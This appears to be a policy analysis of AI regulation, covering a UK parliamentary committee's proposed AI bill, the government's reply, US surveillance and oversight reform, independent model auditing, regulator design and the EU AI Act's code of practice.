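The committee also objected to who is held responsible. British law mostly applies to those who use AI systems, and the large companies that build them can pass liability on to customers who know less about the product. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), points out that no regulator can test a system before release or block it, and that AISI has no statutory power.

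Suppose a warehouse buys software that wrongly flags a packer as slow, and her manager disciplines her. The committee heard of workers whom AI had flagged without reasonable cause. At present, her claim would mostly be against her employer, if she learned about the software. Under the committee's bill, the developer would have had to check for such risks before selling the software, and the employer before using it. If the system posed a high risk to human rights, it would also have needed prior approval. The employer would have to tell staff that it used the software and explain why. A manager merely clicking "approve" would not count as meaningful human involvement. The packer could complain to a single AI regulator, which could punish both the developer and the employer.

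The committee would ban some uses of AI. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*, quotes the proposed bans on subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions and "inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". The committee would also prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including any with "the capacity to evade effective human control". It gives artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples.

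That last ban goes further than many safety researchers would, and it counts against the idea that people who care about discrimination dismiss catastrophe. It would be the hardest part of the bill to enforce. A regulator would have to judge before training whether a model could escape control, and most of the leading laboratories train their models outside Britain. Parliament could keep such a model off the British market but could not stop an American company from building it. The committee's summary doesn't mention this ban, and the committee wanted a public consultation to settle the details of all the bans.

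### The government's reply

The government had already promised part of this in the King's Speech of July 2024, when it said it would seek legislation covering developers of the most powerful models, but no bill followed.

The government missed its 14 November 2026 deadline to answer the committee. Its later response made no commitment to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory footing for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The government said only that it would keep the present framework under review.

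The same round-up contains some support for the government's position, in a case where an existing regulator got a result without any new law. When Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse in Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority reminded businesses that consumer law applies to AI products, and Meta changed its terms to make them fairer. But customers can read the terms and complain about them, while a rejected job applicant may have nothing to complain about until somebody discloses that a program was involved.

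Regulators themselves asked for money more than for powers. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, and that those who appeared before the committee in February wanted more funding and closer cooperation. One of them, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, has about £17 million a year for all its work, roughly a quarter of AISI's budget. The committee's bill would do little for the warehouse packer if the new regulator were funded at a similar level.

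### Limits on the American government

The broadest American proposal is the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Senators Ron Wyden and Mike Lee and two members of the House first introduced in November 2023. That version would have renewed Section 702, the law that lets agencies intercept foreigners' messages, but required a warrant to search for Americans' communications, with exceptions such as emergencies. It would also have stopped agencies from buying Americans' data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

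Congress has not passed the warrant rule, and in mid-November 2026 the future of Section 702 was still unsettled. The rule would also leave a gap unless it covered prompts to a language model.

The Privacy Act of 1974 has a similar gap. It protects personal records that agencies look up by a name or an identifying number, so it might not apply when an agency asks a model to find "people who attended both protests." Hannah Bloch-Wehba argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (2026) that the act needs wider coverage and independent oversight.

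In 2024 Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU proposed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as the overseer. It would examine AI throughout national security, which would have required Congress to extend its remit beyond counterterrorism. But the board is not much use as an independent overseer if the president can remove its members, and in January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democrats, leaving it without a quorum.

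Toh and Ayoub warn that, without oversight and safeguards, the Pentagon's rapid spending on military AI could endanger civil liberties and lives. Their evidence on procurement supports one fairly cheap fix: Congress could again require sole suppliers to certify their costs on contracts well below $10 million. That would save money and give legislators a better view of what the Pentagon is buying. It wouldn't limit how the Pentagon uses what it buys, so Congress would have to write those limits into law separately. Trump removed Biden's framework with a single memorandum, which is a good argument for putting the limits in law.

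EFF argues that governments must not adopt powerful AI without also adopting strong, clear safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*). Trump did the reverse in June 2026, when he rescinded Biden's safeguards before officials had written new ones. Under EFF's rule, an agency would have to wait for the new policy before adopting such AI. Defence officials would object that an enemy won't wait. That objection is stronger for missile defence than for software that sorts immigration files.

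Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some sceptical Republicans might help them regulate AI. But Trump dislikes anything that could slow the industry, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The surveillance bill has better prospects than most because supporters of Section 702 also need something from Congress.

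### Testing that companies don't control

AI Now wants people outside the industry to evaluate AI systems. A company can influence an evaluator by paying for the work, deciding what the evaluator may see, helping to choose the tests or controlling what gets published. Public funding removes only the influence that comes from payment. AISI takes no fees from AI labs, but Anthropic could still release Mythos 5.1 without showing it to the institute first.

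The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed in September 2026 relies on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, whose US policy director AP interviewed, wants audits to be compulsory for every frontier developer. Developers could then not refuse an audit, but auditors might still want to please their clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold, and the agencies gave high ratings to risky ones. A regulator could avoid this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and billing the developer.

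Evaluators can't realistically be completely independent of the AI labs, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it there. Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, for example, previously worked at OpenAI. Barring evaluators from owning shares in or taking money from the companies they test makes more sense than excluding former employees.

### One regulator or several?

The Joint Committee's regulator would cover both the packer's complaint and a model that might escape control, whereas the Commons business committee wants a regulator for the safety and security of advanced AI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, that regulator could pause risky training, require independent checks of a company's claims and suspend a service. Discrimination would presumably stay with the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which can investigate and go to court but can't block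 a release. For the two bodies to have equal powers, Parliament would have to let the commission demand tests and stop a product.

| | One regulator | Separate regulators with equal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Who divides the money between bias and bioweapons | The regulator's managers | Parliament and ministers |
| If a minister wants to drop bias | Narrowing one remit may be enough | The minister has to weaken a separate body |
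| If safeguards against abuse penalise some dialects | One body weighs both harms | Two bodies may issue conflicting orders |
| A harm that fits nobody's subject | The regulator's job by default | Each body may leave it to the other |
| Specialists | Has to hire in every field | Keep existing expertise, but compete for the few people who can test models |

The first two rows matter most to the ethicists. AISI was founded to cover both kinds of harm, and it stopped working on bias before ministers told it to. The managers of a single regulator would be tempted to do the same whenever a frightening new model appeared. A separate body with its own budget is harder to neglect without anyone noticing, though ministers can still underfund it.

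The case for a single AI regulator is that dividing the job among existing regulators works badly. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes argues that having many regulators who know their own fields but not AI looks in practice like "no competent regulator at all". Opinion has shifted since 2020, when the Committee on Standards in Public Life concluded that Britain needed no new AI regulator and that existing ones should adapt, as ITPro reported in *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*.

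Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* suggests a compromise in which a statutory central body would bring the existing regulators together, make sure they have enough resources and fill the gaps between them. This is probably the best of the three designs for people who suffer everyday harms, as long as the central body can't take money from the equality regulator. But the design does nothing to prevent an expensive argument about who is in charge.

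### What the European law suggests

The EU's AI Act comes closest to testing what happens when one law covers everything together. Its stated purpose includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and it has rules for hiring software as well as for frontier models. But enforcement is split between national authorities, which supervise most high-risk systems, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. According to the Commission, a recent package of amendments centralises some of this work by giving the AI Office oversight of systems built on those models.

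The code of practice for general-purpose models shows how the two kinds of harm fared under one roof. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
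- harmful manipulation

In a second step, companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks. The code gives discrimination as an example, but each company decides whether its own model poses such a risk. Early drafts put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list, but the third draft, of March 2025, took it off.

This is defensible, because the Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and even a very simple program can discriminate. The Act handles discrimination mainly through its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, which apply however simple the software is. But lawmakers have postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest, whereas the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. So even a law that names fundamental rights in its first article addressed catastrophic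 risks first. Unlike the British institute's remit, the Act still covers rights, though it exempts systems used only for national security.

### Expertise, cost and secrets

In *AI & Human Rights*, the solicitors Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) doubt that one regulator could know enough about fields as different as healthcare and legal services, and fear that it would apply the same rules to all of them. This is a serious objection to replacing the medical regulator, but a weaker one to a central body that tests the underlying model and leaves oversight of its use in hospitals to specialist regulators.

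They also report the industry's worry that excessive regulation would stifle innovation, since companies keep updating AI products after release. If every update needed approval, a developer might delay a useful repair. Regulators could require new approval only when a change affects the risk, but someone would still have to decide which changes do. Ebers (2024) lists double regulatory burdens and overlapping enforcement among the EU AI Act's problems. For example, a company that makes an AI medical device has to comply with both the law on AI and the law on medical devices.

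The Joint Committee would keep the burden light for low-risk uses such as shopping and event planning. The duties it would place on developers might save small customers money. If 300 councils buy the same benefits software, it is cheaper for the developer to test it properly once than for each council to investigate it.

The hardest objection is that an intelligence agency won't readily show a rights regulator which models it uses or whom it watches, and a leak could ruin an operation. But in Britain the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, already sees such material. He inspects the intelligence agencies, and his office's judges must approve the agencies' most intrusive warrants. Parliament could give that office technical staff to examine the agencies' AI, or give a few of the new regulator's staff security clearance. The public would still learn little, but somebody independent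 could order an agency to stop.

The committee's bill may not apply to the intelligence agencies. The committee wants the bill to fully implement the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Britain has signed but not ratified. The convention lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, so Parliament could follow it faithfully without much changing how the agencies use AI.
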